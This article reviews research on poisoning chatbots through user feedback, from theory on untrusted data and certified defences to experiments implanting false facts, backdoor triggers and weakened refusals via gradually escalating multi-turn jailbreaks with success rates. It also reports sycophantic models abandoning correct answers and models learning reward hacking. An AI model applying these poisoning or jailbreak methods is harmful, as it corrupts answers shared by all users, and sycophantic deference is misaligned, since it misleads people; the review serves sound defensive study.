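### Learning when most of the data is bad

A majority vote fails once liars outnumber honest users, but the data may still be useful. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) assumes that some fraction of the data is honest and makes no assumption about the rest, which an attacker might have written. If half the data is bad, the attacker can make it look just like the honest half but centred on a different value, and no method can tell which half is real. However, a learner can still return a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to correct.

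Suppose a fifth of users' reports about how long a museum visit takes are honest and cluster around two hours. False reports close to two hours barely move the estimate. False reports of five hours could move it a lot, but they form a separate cluster, so the learner lists both values and any others with similar support. The length of the list depends on the honest fraction, not on the amount of data.

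A small set of verified examples is then enough to pick the right answer from the list. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 100 candidates needs about twice as many as a list of 10. But verification does not make any of the candidates more precise. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, a 2025 paper, points out that earlier methods produced inaccurate lists, so the final answer was inaccurate too.

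These results apply only partly to a chat service. Charikar and colleagues proved them for problems with a convex loss, such as estimating an average, in which a learner cannot get stuck at a false optimum. The loss of a large language model is not convex. The verified examples must also come from the same source as the honest data. Staff who verify the opening hours of 100 museums could expose a group that lies about museums in general, but not a group that lies about only one museum and tells the truth about the rest.

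### Finding the reliable raters

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applied a similar idea to ratings. A manager asks a crowd to rate many items in order to find the best ones. Only some raters are reliable, while the rest may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so their ratings form one large cluster. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size. The manager can find the right one by rating a few items and comparing those ratings with each cluster's. When fewer than half the raters are reliable, the manager's ratings are essential, because liars could copy the reliable raters' pattern with the items shuffled, and the raters' data alone would not show which group was honest.

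The work required of each person does not grow with the size of the crowd, which makes the result attractive for a service with millions of users. However, the formula is steep. The number of ratings per rater scales as:

1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

Here β is the fraction of items the manager wants to keep, α is the fraction of reliable raters, and ε is the acceptable loss in average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. If the manager wants the best tenth of items, a fifth of raters are reliable, and the acceptable loss is 0.1, the formula gives 12.5 million ratings per rater, compared with about 1,000 for the manager, before constant and logarithmic factors. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number of ratings per rater can probably be reduced.

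The method also assumes that the manager assigns items to raters at random, that reliable raters make independent errors, and that they broadly share the manager's view of quality. Chatbot users choose their own questions, so many answers will never have a second rater. For a chatbot, "reliable" means agreeing with the company's staff, which is reasonable for opening hours but less so for a dispute over who owns a statue.

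Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, tried to do without a manager's ratings of individual answers. They observe that companies can test paid raters with questions whose answers are known, but cannot choose what ordinary users ask. Instead, the service sometimes shows a user two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker one. If people in general prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, a user who picks it 70% of the time is probably paying attention, while one who picks it 50% of the time is probably clicking at random. A user at 60% would score 0.5 for attentiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. The service then trains only on ratings from attentive users.

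This method handles careless users but not hostile ones, because its scale cannot represent a user who deliberately picks the worse answer. A liar could also rate hundreds of ordinary answers carefully, earn a high score and then lie about one museum. The method may also discard honest users whose tastes favour the weaker model.

### Raters who gain by misreporting

Some users have a reason to misreport even though they are neither careless nor malicious. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied such users in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of preference tuning that usually fits a reward model to people's choices and then trains the main model to score well on it.

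One of their examples involves two users who rate a model's answers. Suppose one values only brevity and the other only detail. The model can give a balanced answer, which scores 1/2 on each quality, or a terse one, which scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on detail. If both users rate honestly, the balanced answer has a total value of 1 and the terse one 3/4, so training favours the balanced answer.

Now suppose the first user pretends to dislike detail as much as they like brevity. This cancels the second user's liking for detail, so the apparent value of the balanced answer falls to 1/2 and training favours the terse one. The first user's benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the second user's falls from 1/2 to 0. With more raters, the damage can be much worse. For one existing method, Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily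 bad in the worst case.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. A classic theorem about voting implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues used this theorem to show that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit in the worst case.

They offer a compromise based on medians. Suppose five users' ratings imply that they value brevity at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the last user exaggerates and reports 100, the average jumps from 0.52 to about 20, but the median stays at 0.5. Under further assumptions, including that a user's values are a weighted sum of known features, the possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero as each user rates more answers. However, one term in the error bound grows with the number of users, and to hold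 it constant, the number of ratings per user must rise with the square of the number of users. Chatbot users may rate only a handful of answers each. The median also fails if one party controls three of the five accounts.

How much raters can manipulate the outcome depends on what they can misreport. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if raters can change only which answer they choose, and not how consistently they choose it, RLHF approaches a separate vote on each issue that is strategyproof, meaning raters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. Exaggerated consistency is therefore a large part of the problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still lists how to design feedback systems that resist strategic raters as an unsolved question.

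A strategyproof system gives users a reason to report their preferences honestly, but even a perfect one would not protect facts, because some users prefer false answers. A rival attraction, for example, would prefer a chatbot that wrongly says the museum is closed.

### How many false preferences an attack needs

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many invented preference pairs an attacker must add to an honest dataset to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) summarises the result as showing that this number grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset, which supports the idea that honest feedback dilutes poison. Nika and colleagues also found that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference model than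 RLHF does, and that this difference grows as the attacker's goal gets further from the reference model.

Yang and colleagues studied an attacker who reverses existing preferences instead of adding new ones. On a chat service, an added pair resembles a rating from a new false account, while a reversed one resembles a lie from someone who would otherwise have rated honestly. In a simplified version of DPO, they proved that each reversal changes the training gradient (the direction and strength of the push on the weights) by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights are. To make the attacker's target the end point of training, these changes must add up to cancel the push away from it. This gives a minimum:

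number of reversals ≥ G / (2β)

G is the strength of the push away from the target, and β is the same constant as in the DPO loss. If G is 10 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 50 reversals. Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can reach a particular target. A developer could check these conditions against a dataset, but would first have to guess the attacker's target.

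Honest comparisons and a penalty for straying from the reference model both push the model away from the attacker's target. If the attacker lies about a museum that no honest comparison mentions, only the penalty counteracts the lie, and an attacker who can add new pairs may need very few. Both analyses assume a model far simpler than a chatbot, so experiments are needed to measure how much honest data dilutes an attack on real language models.

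### Guarantees from partitioned training

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that a particular answer would stay the same if an attacker changed up to a certain number of training examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains one by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a sub-model on each, and having the sub-models vote on each answer. A fixed calculation on each example itself decides which part it joins, so adding one example affects only one sub-model.

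Suppose 240 sub-models vote on the museum's closing day, with 150 for Monday and 90 for Tuesday. In the worst case, each poisoned example switches one vote from Monday to Tuesday. Thirty of them would tie the vote at 120 each, so Monday still wins with up to about 30, depending on how the system breaks ties. Altering an existing example can affect two sub-models, because it counts as removing one example and adding another, so the limit falls to about 15 alterations.

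The proof doesn't assume that the original data was clean. If up to 30 of the examples are already poisoned additions, removing them would not change the answer. But the certificate shows only that the answer is stable, so if most users share a mistake, the vote may certify it.

With more sub-models, the guarantee can cover more changes to the training data, up to half the number of sub-models, but each sub-model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi used 1,200 sub-models on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The system was 95.9% accurate, and for at least half of the test images, the correct answer was guaranteed not to change if up to 448 training examples were added or removed. CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, was much harder. With 50 sub-models, accuracy was 70.2% and the guarantee for at least half of the images covered nine changes. With 250, accuracy fell to 55.7%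 and the guarantee to five changes, because the weaker sub-models disagreed more.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that a certificate for a single vote does not cover a whole reply, because changing one token changes the context for every later token. Differences in wording between two replies can also be harmless, while a difference in a single number can be dangerous. They therefore distinguish guarantees that a reply will not change from guarantees that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful reply.

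In their largest experiment, they split 50,000 examples of software-tool use among 500 copies of a small language model and fine-tuned each copy on its 100 examples. For the typical request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system choose a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. However, running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them side by side would restore the speed, but it would require enough hardware to run hundreds of models at once, which would be enormously expensive for a frontier model.

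The guarantees were weaker for preference data, which is closer to what chatbot users supply. With 20 sub-models and ordinary voting, on average only about the first six tokens of a reply were guaranteed to stay unchanged after one poisoned example, and half a token or less after nine poisoned examples. Voting with a run-off raised these figures to about eight tokens and one token. The guarantees assume the worst possible attacker, and the ensembles did better than the guaranteed level against an actual attack.

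Another drawback of partitioning is that it blocks a true correction from a single user just as it blocks a single lie. If one person reports the museum's new closing day, the report reaches only one sub-model, and the others outvote it.

### A fact that only one user knows

Better algorithms may not remove this drawback. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to answer a question correctly, no defence can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. They proved this for several kinds of problem. If it holds generally, partitioning is already close to the best possible defence, provided the sub-models learn as efficiently as possible.

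One of their proofs concerns unrelated facts, where knowing one doesn't help predict another. Suppose a million statements cover 100,000 such facts, with ten statements for each. A learner needs on the order of 100,000 examples before it is likely to have seen any particular fact. The limit is then on the order of ten poisoned statements, about as many as the true statements about that fact. The other 999,990 statements don't protect it. If only one user has mentioned a museum, one lie may be enough to mislead the model about it.

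No voting rule can solve this, because a true report from one user can look identical to a lie from another. In one case, a museum has begun closing on Mondays, and the only user who knows says so. In another, the museum still opens on Mondays, and a single user falsely says it doesn't. If the two users write the same words and have similar accounts, the training data is the same in both cases. A learner that sees only this data must respond the same way to both, so it will either accept the lie in the second case or reject the truth in the first.

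A developer can still choose whether to risk accepting false reports or rejecting true ones. If 99 out of 100 uncorroborated reports are true, a model that accepts them all will usually be right. But liars choose their targets, and the proportion of true reports may fall once they learn that the system accepts reports without corroboration. If the system requires three matching reports, an attacker needs three accounts, but the system also excludes every fact that only one or two users report. If it requires ten, the attacker needs only seven more accounts, and the system excludes many more true facts.

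The comparison assumes that the learner has only the users' statements. Evidence that differs between the two worlds, such as a photograph of the museum's door or a call to its front desk, can distinguish them, but only if the liar doesn't control it. A rival attraction that can open a chatbot account can also publish a false web page. The proof by Wang, Levine and Feizi has a similar limit. It covers only learners that would believe the opposite just as readily if the labels were reversed, which excludes a language model that already knows something about museums.

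If there is no such evidence yet, a developer can keep the update in the user's own adapter until the museum changes its website. A lie would then mislead nobody else. A curator's assistant would learn the new closing day immediately, but visitors would still get the old hours.

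## Experiments on teaching models false facts

The theoretical results cover learners far simpler than a chatbot, so researchers have also tried to teach false facts to real language models. Some used only ratings, while others used invented documents or plain statements.

### Teaching a falsehood with ratings alone

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel and colleagues tested whether a user who controls only prompts and ratings could make a model assert something false to everyone else.

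If the model would rarely state a falsehood on its own, the attacker writes a prompt that makes it choose roughly at random between the false statement and a true one. The attacker then approves the false answers and disapproves of the true ones.

Ratings have the most effect when the model is unsure. Suppose the model chooses between two answers and gives the false one with probability p. Each approval raises the false answer's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, but the attacker can approve that answer only when it appears, which is in a fraction p of attempts. The average effect of an attempt is therefore proportional to p × (1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99.

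Models of very different strength produced the false statement in response to such prompts. GPT-5 did so in 43% of samples, Qwen 2.5-7B in about 47% and Zephyr-7B in 68%. Hillel and colleagues did not train GPT-5, so its figure shows that a user can get a strong model to write the falsehood, but not that ratings would then change the model.

The main experiments used KTO to train an adapter on Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The training set held 2,000 rated answers, with 1,800 from a public collection of ordinary preference data and 200 from the simulated attacker. One of the attacker's falsehoods was that an invented animal called a wag lives in the jungles of Africa. After training, the model had to choose between a statement that described the wag as real and one that denied that it exists.

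| What the model learned from | Choice of the false statement |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 5% |
| Ratings on the attacker's prompt | 51% |
| Ratings on the attacker's prompt with the target question added | 65% |
| False answers placed directly in the training data | 97% |

A model that guessed between the two statements would score 50%. The 51% therefore shows that the ratings removed the model's justified doubt about wags, but not that they taught it to believe in them. The 65% is better evidence that the model learned the falsehood.

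The model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, stayed around 60%. A developer who relied on such a test would not have noticed the attack.

Hillel and colleagues also taught the model fake financial news, such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index. Before the attack, the model chose the false headline about a third of the time, perhaps because small models often guess about finance. After training on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned, it chose the false headline 80.7% of the time.

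The third target was code. The attacker approved programs that didn't check a website's security certificate. Skipping this check lets a third party intercept the data. After training, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions. The secure and insecure versions both fetched the requested data, so a programmer who only tested whether the code ran would have missed the fault.

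### When the model answers in its own words

The expanded 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* added open-ended tests because few people ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements about an animal. In these tests, the model answered questions such as "What is a wag?" and GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the taught falsehood.

For the invented animal and the fake news, the attack mostly failed this test. When Hillel and colleagues used training sets of up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40% of them poisoned, the model reverted to what it had learned before. The falsehood appeared only in a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, where it showed up in 16% of answers. A poster by Hillel and colleagues gives slightly different figures for large volumes of training data: 11% for the animal and 8% for the news.

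Insecure code was much easier to teach. With the standard 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the code attack only had to make the model favour something it already knew how to write, whereas teaching it about the wag meant displacing its knowledge that no such animal exists.

That cannot be the whole explanation. When Hillel and colleagues put the false answers directly in the training data, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers, so preference tuning can teach such a fact thoroughly. The ratings attack seems to break down when what the model learned under the attacker's contrived prompt has to carry over to an ordinary question. The training itself may also be a cause. In the open-ended runs, Hillel and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth and went through the data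 three times instead of once, because the model would otherwise have collapsed.

This means a model could learn more from a sincere user's rating than from an attacker's, provided it makes the false claim unprompted. Suppose a user asks in plain words when the museum opened, the model wrongly says 1912, and the user, who believes it, clicks thumbs-up. The resulting training example pairs an ordinary question with a false answer, as the directly inserted examples did, so the model doesn't have to carry the falsehood over from a contrived prompt. Nobody has tested how the two kinds of rating compare.

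The learning rule also matters. Hillel and colleagues repeated the wag experiment with DPO and found the falsehood in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. The 11% is far below the 51% or 65% found with KTO, although they call the effects comparable. The lower figure fits the analysis by Ethayarajh and colleagues, in which a model's prior knowledge can persist despite contrary preferences under DPO but not under KTO.

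The experiments have other limits. They used a handful of targets, mostly on one small model from 2023, and a program assembled the attacker's conversations. Nobody in the ordinary data had asked about wags, so no honest user contradicted the attacker. Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards of commercial services, which might discard ratings on such odd prompts.

### Does honest feedback dilute the lie?

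The July 2025 version of *LLM Hypnosis* tested dilution by mixing fake financial news with different amounts of ordinary feedback. With 2,000 ordinary examples, poisoning raised the rate of false choices from 26.75% to 85%. With 10,000, it raised the rate from 32% to 73%. Five times as much ordinary feedback therefore reduced the increase from about 58 percentage points to 41. If the effect had shrunk in proportion to the dilution, the increase would have been about 12 points.

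The number of ratings the attacker needs is less certain. The 2026 version attributes the 73% to one poisoned example for every 100 ordinary ones, which does not match the earlier version. It also reports that the effect became statistically significant with 100 poisoned examples.

Hillel and colleagues say the dilution was weak because all the poisoned examples push the weights in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback pushes them in unrelated directions. For example, a thumbs-up for a good poem does nothing to cancel a false claim about the stock market. Ratings from people who had read the false headline and rejected it would presumably have cancelled some of the effect.

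A large chat service could dilute an attack far more than 100 to 1. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested dilution on that scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reports the experiment with 250 malicious documents mentioned earlier. They trained models of four sizes from scratch and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into each training set. In each of these documents, a trigger phrase came before random gibberish. An attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

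The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

A second set of experiments more closely resembled how chatbots are trained. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but added examples in which it complied whenever a trigger appeared. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

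These results do not carry over directly to user feedback. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attacker writes the entire training example, which a user who only gives ratings cannot do. Their models also learned by imitating examples, not from ratings.

The biggest difference is the trigger, which appears in no honest document, so training on clean data never teaches the model anything that conflicts with the attack. Much the same is true of a lie about an obscure museum, because few honest documents mention the museum.

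This also helps reconcile the experiments with the theory of Nika and colleagues, in which an attacker needs more invented preferences as the honest dataset grows. In their analysis, the honest data pulls the model away from the attacker's target, but most of the honest data in the experiments was irrelevant to that target. Honest feedback therefore seems to protect a fact only to the extent that it concerns that fact, as the conjecture by Wang, Levine and Feizi would also predict.

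### How deeply a model can believe a falsehood

A model that picks the wrong answer on a test may only be repeating a phrase, or it may have absorbed the falsehood so thoroughly that it reasons from it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure the difference. The paper calls a belief deep if the model applies it to related tasks, keeps it when challenged and represents it internally in the same way as genuine knowledge.

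Their most effective method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the falsehood is true, and a second model trains on them. For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 falsehoods this way in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Zephyr-7B.

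One of the falsehoods was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would apply it, the researchers asked for things like smart oven software or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models applied most of the falsehoods in such tasks, even when the question did not mention the subject directly.

Most of the beliefs also persisted when challenged directly. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, belief fell only slightly. They also had a second model argue against each falsehood over four turns, and the trained models often argued back, citing details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning did not consistently help a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model return to the true fact.

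Plausibility limited how well the training worked. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Falsehoods about recent events, which contradicted little of what the model had already learned, held up much better.

Slocum and colleagues found the same divide in the model's internal activity. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to separate true statements from false ones. A strict version of the probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed every invented event set after the model's training data ended, and three of the five set before. A false claim about a museum's opening hours is more like these invented events than like a false claim about gravity, so it might be among the hardest errors to detect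 with a probe.

No ordinary user could supply 40,000 documents about one museum, so these experiments show how deeply training can implant a false belief, but not how deeply a few ratings would. The variety of the documents was an important reason the belief became so deep, and an attacker who rates the same sentence 200 times supplies very little variety.

Models hold false facts given in the prompt much less firmly than those trained into their weights. When Slocum and colleagues put a false fact in the prompt along with persuasive arguments for it, the model used it in related tasks but often gave it up in debate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to strengthen such beliefs by first training models, with 200 to 500 documents per fact, to accept facts supplied in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but under repeated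 push-back the models still gave up these beliefs more easily than those trained into the weights with 10,000 documents each.

A saved memory reaches the model through its prompt, so the same weakness should help a user who has stored something false. If the user later questions the museum's closing day, the model may reconsider. A falsehood in the shared weights would be harder to correct by questioning the model, and the people who encountered it would have less reason to question it.

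Even a belief that passes many tests may not change how the model thinks. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers) as acceptable behaviour. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but when they later learned to do it, they still developed the broader bad behaviour that the documents should have prevented. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can predictably add new associations but does not easily override old ones. Hillel and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the wag, and Slocum and colleagues from the inverse cube law.

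### How long a taught falsehood lasts

Hillel and colleagues call the changes from their attack persistent, meaning they outlast the conversation in which the attacker gave the ratings. But they ran their tests straight after training, whereas a chat service would keep training its model on other people's feedback.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tracked facts through such later training. They taught Qwen3 models invented facts, most of which contradicted common knowledge. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model learned twenty facts one after another. For each fact, they trained a new adapter and merged it into the weights, without revisiting earlier facts.

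The experiments compared two ways of teaching a model false facts. In the first, the model was trained repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats. In the second, it was trained on 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. One of the facts was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model trained only on the repeated statement could often recite a fact like this but not work out, for instance, that a Zorvathine container would melt if it held liquid nitrogen. Across the experiments, such models stated the relevant fact without properly answering the question in 26 to 28% of cases, compared with 3 or 4% for models trained on varied examples.

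The difference grew with time. After all twenty facts, the model taught by repetition correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, and the model taught with varied examples correctly answered 46%. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

One person who keeps repeating a lie in the same words may therefore teach the model something it can recite for a while but hardly use. Many people who honestly share a mistake would each word it differently, providing the variety that makes a fact usable. On this evidence, a model could learn an error that many users picked up from a popular guidebook more thoroughly than a deliberate lie.

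To find out why facts disappeared, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact, followed by ten others, and separately varied how they taught the first fact and the later ones. The model afterwards answered 8 to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly if the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44 to 48% if they came as varied examples. How the model learned the first fact made no clear difference. Whether a falsehood survives may therefore depend mostly on what the model learns next, which neither the attacker nor the mistaken user controls. The researchers caution that repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did, so the size of the later updates may explain part of the result.

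A fact can also leave traces after the model seems to have forgotten it. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which the model had learned a fact from repeated statements and later failed every question about it. Learning the fact had raised the probability the model gave to a sentence stating it, and a median of 69% of that increase remained, measured on a logarithmic scale. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from facts taught later, which suggests that the newer facts had blocked access to the old one without erasing it.

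A developer who checks a model by asking it questions could therefore conclude too early that a falsehood is gone. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could bring the forgotten facts back, and their measure uses only one sentence per fact. Their training also made the model worse across a range of tasks. After it was taught twenty facts with varied examples, its average score on a small set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. A company would be unlikely to release a model that had deteriorated so much.

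Souly and colleagues saw slower decay when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the behaviour faded gradually, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. None of these experiments tested how a falsehood would hold up over the months of mixed feedback that a real service would collect.

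### When the user is honestly wrong

A user can teach a model a false fact by mistake, without special prompts. For example, a user who got the wrong opening year from an old guidebook may object when the model gives the right one. If the model then accepts the wrong year, hindsight distillation trains it to give that year before anyone objects. Researchers have often measured how readily models abandon correct answers, as part of studying sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy.

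In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. When the models could reply at length, they abandoned between 3.6% and 19.7% of their correct answers but corrected between a third and a half of their wrong ones, so the objection raised accuracy in most settings.

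The benefit depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Here a is the share of answers that were right, c is the share of wrong answers the model repairs, and k is the share of right answers it abandons. The change is positive when a is below c / (c + k). Lee challenged every answer, but real users object only to some. For them, a can stand for the share of objections that are mistaken, meaning those made to right answers. If that share is above c / (c + k), giving way loses more right answers than it gains.

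Other models fare much worse. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) examined models trained to solve chemistry problems. When told they were wrong, the models abandoned 22 to 32% of their correct answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. The paper concludes that the models treated the feedback as an instruction to change the answer rather than as evidence. The table applies Lee's formula to both sets of results.

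| Model and subject | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Mistaken objections at which harm equals benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 3.6% | 49.6% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% |
| OLMo-2 7B, general knowledge | 19.7% | 33.7% | 63% |
| Chemistry models | 22–32% | about 6% | 16–21% |

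If a quarter of users' objections were mistaken, accepting them all would still fix more errors than it added for the first four, but it would add more than it fixed for the chemistry models. This calculation weighs a new error the same as a fix, which may understate the harm of an error in weights that all users share.

The share of user objections that are mistaken therefore matters, but the data used for hindsight distillation does not provide it. More than half of the WildFeedback conversations used in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* contain some dissatisfaction, but this does not show that the users were right.

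Many real corrections also name an answer, as "No, it opened in 1912" does. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that adding a specific answer to the objection raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points across three small models. Part of this increase is expected, since a model can't deliberately adopt an answer it hasn't been given. In training, though, a named year gives the model a specific false answer to learn, whereas a bare objection may only make it less sure of 1897.

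The audit by Gupta and colleagues also shows that such measurements are sensitive to the layout of the prompt. When they moved the instruction on reply format from the objection to the original question, one model gave way 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. SycEval, the benchmark they examined, had reported that proprietary models changed their answers to suit the user on 56.52% of mathematics problems when the objection followed the answer. That figure includes changes from wrong to right, so it doesn't measure how often users talked the models out of correct answers.

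Confidence only partly protects a model from abandoning a correct answer. Lee found that Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had assigned at least 90% probability. In a test with short replies, telling the model not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference.

The length of the reply mattered more. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 43.2% when it had room to reason. The share of right answers it abandoned fell much less, from 13.6% to 8.4%. Hindsight distillation gives the model no room to reason about the correction, because it only recalculates the probabilities of the answer already written. If the same pattern holds there, the method would lose most of the benefit of true corrections but a smaller share of the harm from false ones. However, Lee measured changed answers, while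 hindsight distillation also learns from smaller shifts in probability.

Researchers disagree about where the deference comes from. Many blame preference tuning, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the chemistry models gave way most after that stage of training. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that, before any preference tuning, small models abandon their answers about half the time when challenged without any supporting argument. If preference tuning adds to the tendency, a service that trained on ratings and corrections together could make its model more likely to accept the next mistaken correction.

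No published experiment appears to have trained a model on users' wrong corrections and then measured how far the errors spread. Such an experiment would have to test the model on more than the question that was corrected. A model that learned the wrong year, 1912, from one mistaken visitor might repeat it to other users, use it to work out the museum's age, or become more likely to accept corrections on every subject.

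The closest evidence comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who also tested distillation. Their teacher was a copy of the model with the invented fact in its prompt, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing the fact. Hindsight distillation is nearly the same, except that the teacher's prompt contains a user's correction instead of a plain statement. In the version closest to hindsight distillation, the model still answered 31% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly after learning all twenty. The procedure can therefore write false facts into a model's weights, at least when the training covers each fact with 24 varied prompts, whereas a single user's correction would supply only one.

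Another experiment suggests that models may learn less from corrections than expected. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) trained two small models on verified corrections of errors in their reasoning. The models became better at predicting the text of the corrections but not reliably better at recovering from errors, and their accuracy sometimes fell. The pilot was small, with at most 25 test questions per model, and the models could already answer about nine in ten. If models can fail to learn from true corrections, they may also fail to learn from false ones, though a single wrong date is simpler to learn than a repaired chain of reasoning.

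## Experiments on teaching models harmful behaviour

Teaching a model to behave harmfully can be easier than teaching it a false fact. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but this training often doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. An attacker may therefore only have to weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

None of the experiments below changed a model that the public was using. In some, the attacker could do only what an ordinary user can, such as send messages or rate replies. In others, researchers wrote whole training examples, so the results only suggest what data from users could do.

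### An adapter that learns during the conversation

Feng and colleagues built a chat service that updates an adapter on each message a user sends, using the test-time learning rule described earlier. They tested whether a user with access only to the chat window could weaken the model's refusals through these updates.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and had another language model write a sequence of twelve messages for each. Each sequence starts with a harmless question, moves towards the harmful request in small steps and makes the request outright in the twelfth message. The service trained an adapter on the first eleven messages, then used it to answer the twelfth.

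Gradual escalation can overcome a model's refusals even if its weights never change, so Feng and colleagues sent the same messages to a frozen copy of each model to isolate the effect of the updates. A judge model scored each final reply from 1 to 10 for how fully it met the harmful request, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success. In the table, "best of ten" is the share of requests for which at least one of ten randomly sampled replies succeeded.

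| Model | One answer, frozen | One answer, with updates | Best of ten, frozen | Best of ten, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, the updates raised the success rate by 13.00 percentage points for single answers and 22.25 points for best of ten. The best-of-ten figure matters more if an attacker can keep asking for new replies. At least half of the sequences succeeded against the two Qwen models even when the models were frozen. Far fewer succeeded against the frozen Llama and Gemma models, but the updates more than doubled their best-of-ten rates.

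Each model received only 100 requests, so the smallest rise in single answers, 10 points on Gemma, is a net gain of ten requests. But the rise appeared on all four models.

### What the adapter learned

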